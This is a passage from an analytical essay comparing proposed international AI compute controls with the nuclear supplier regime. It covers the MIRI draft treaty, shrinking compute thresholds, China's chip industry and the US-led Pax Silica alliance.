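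The proposals concede part of this point. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models trained above their proposed limit by mid-2025, and accept that nobody can stop people from using the published ones. They would ban only large amounts of further training. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI companies could protect their model weights from terrorists but not from the most capable governments. They want governments to agree to ban the release of models with the skills of an expert virologist.

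The MIRI draft goes further in controlling know-how than any nuclear supplier rule. It would ban research that makes AI training much more efficient, and inspectors would interview researchers and monitor where they worked. The draft cites the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen discovered it. American courts have never settled whether that is constitutional. The best-known case ended in 1979, when the government dropped its attempt to stop The Progressive from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb. The MIRI ban would raise the same constitutional question and affect a far larger industry, though according to the draft, only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

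### No equivalent of a bomb's worth of uranium

The IAEA plans its inspections around "significant quantities", such as 25 kilograms of uranium-235 or 8 kilograms of plutonium. The Peace Research Center Prague (2024) argues that any similar quantity for computing power would have to keep changing, because better algorithms keep reducing how much a given model needs. It expects export controls to go out of date for the same reason.

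This could happen quickly. The MIRI draft cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year, or a ninth after two years. A model as capable as one that now takes 10<sup>24</sup> operations would then need about 1.1 × 10<sup>23</sup>, and the 16 unmonitored H100s could train it in 81 days instead of two years. A treaty could lower its limits, and the MIRI draft lets the head of its technical body do so immediately for 30 days in an emergency. But the limits would soon reach ordinary computers. The draft would therefore also restrict research, because its threshold would not hold for long otherwise.

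AI Frontiers raises a related objection, that AI's strategic value is "continuous, not binary". A country either has a nuclear weapon or does not, whereas a slightly better model gives a slightly greater advantage. It may also be hard to tell when a country has crossed an important line. American aircraft detected the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949 by collecting its debris on paper filters. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* says there is unlikely to be an equivalent for superintelligence.

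Nuclear suppliers had a version of this problem, because a country that enriches uranium for reactors can come close to a weapon without breaking any rules. Suppliers still set technical limits, such as the frequency range Britain used to control inverters, but the physics of uranium did not change after they set them.

Chips might also become less important. AI Frontiers suggests this could happen if spending ever more on computing stops producing rapid breakthroughs. Hendrycks and colleagues point to a correlation of more than 95 percent between the computation used to train a model and its scores on standard tests. That supports controlling chips for now, but it is weak evidence about future methods. Belfield admits the case for his plan would be much weaker if computing power stopped driving progress or if developers learned to train large models on scattered chips.

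### China as both customer and producer

Most of the states that nuclear suppliers tried to exclude could not make the equipment themselves. China, the main target of American chip controls, has its own AI chips and some of the world's best open models. Controls give it a reason to build the rest of the industry, and if it succeeds, it can sell chips to other buyers the group refuses.

The best reply is that few companies can make the most advanced chips. Belfield cites research that found between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide for each dual-use item on the NSG's list, whereas many steps in the AI chip supply chain have one to three. Two or three companies dominate the fast memory that AI chips require. In September 2024 he wrote that a full Chinese supply chain was "years if not decades away", and that most assessments considered smuggling small.

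Epoch AI's estimates suggest that his claim about smuggling has held up poorly. His point about manufacturing has held up better, because China's prototype EUV machine had not produced a working chip by the end of 2025. But the concentration of manufacturing outside China only delays Chinese companies, and nobody knows for how long. It would matter less with each step of the process that they learned to do themselves.

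The MIRI draft would put China in charge alongside the United States. This would avoid creating a powerful outside supplier, but it would require both countries to stop competing for the most advanced AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think China could be persuaded to guard its own chips from terrorists, much as the United States helped Russia secure its nuclear material after the Soviet Union broke up. That goal is less ambitious and more realistic, but it would not keep American chips out of China.

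The AI supplier groups that exist or that industry leaders want mostly exclude China. At the G7 summit in June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a trade framework for chips and critical components that excludes China, according to ICT Business' *Tech Bosses Urged G7 to Support US-Led AI Group*. The United States had already launched Pax Silica in December 2025, partly to coordinate export controls on advanced chips. ThePrint listed Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates among the original participants. Including Singapore and the Emirates could help control chips passing through those countries, if their governments enforce what they agree to.

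In mid-2026 the European Union was about to join Pax Silica, according to Newswav's *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'*. India had already joined, although Washington had left it out at first. Newswav named three EU countries as members but not the Netherlands, the home of ASML, so it is unclear whether the Netherlands belongs. France was again among the strongest sceptics. Its diplomats had worried in 1974 about joining a nuclear "cartel", and this time it described the initiative as an attempt to colonise Europe.
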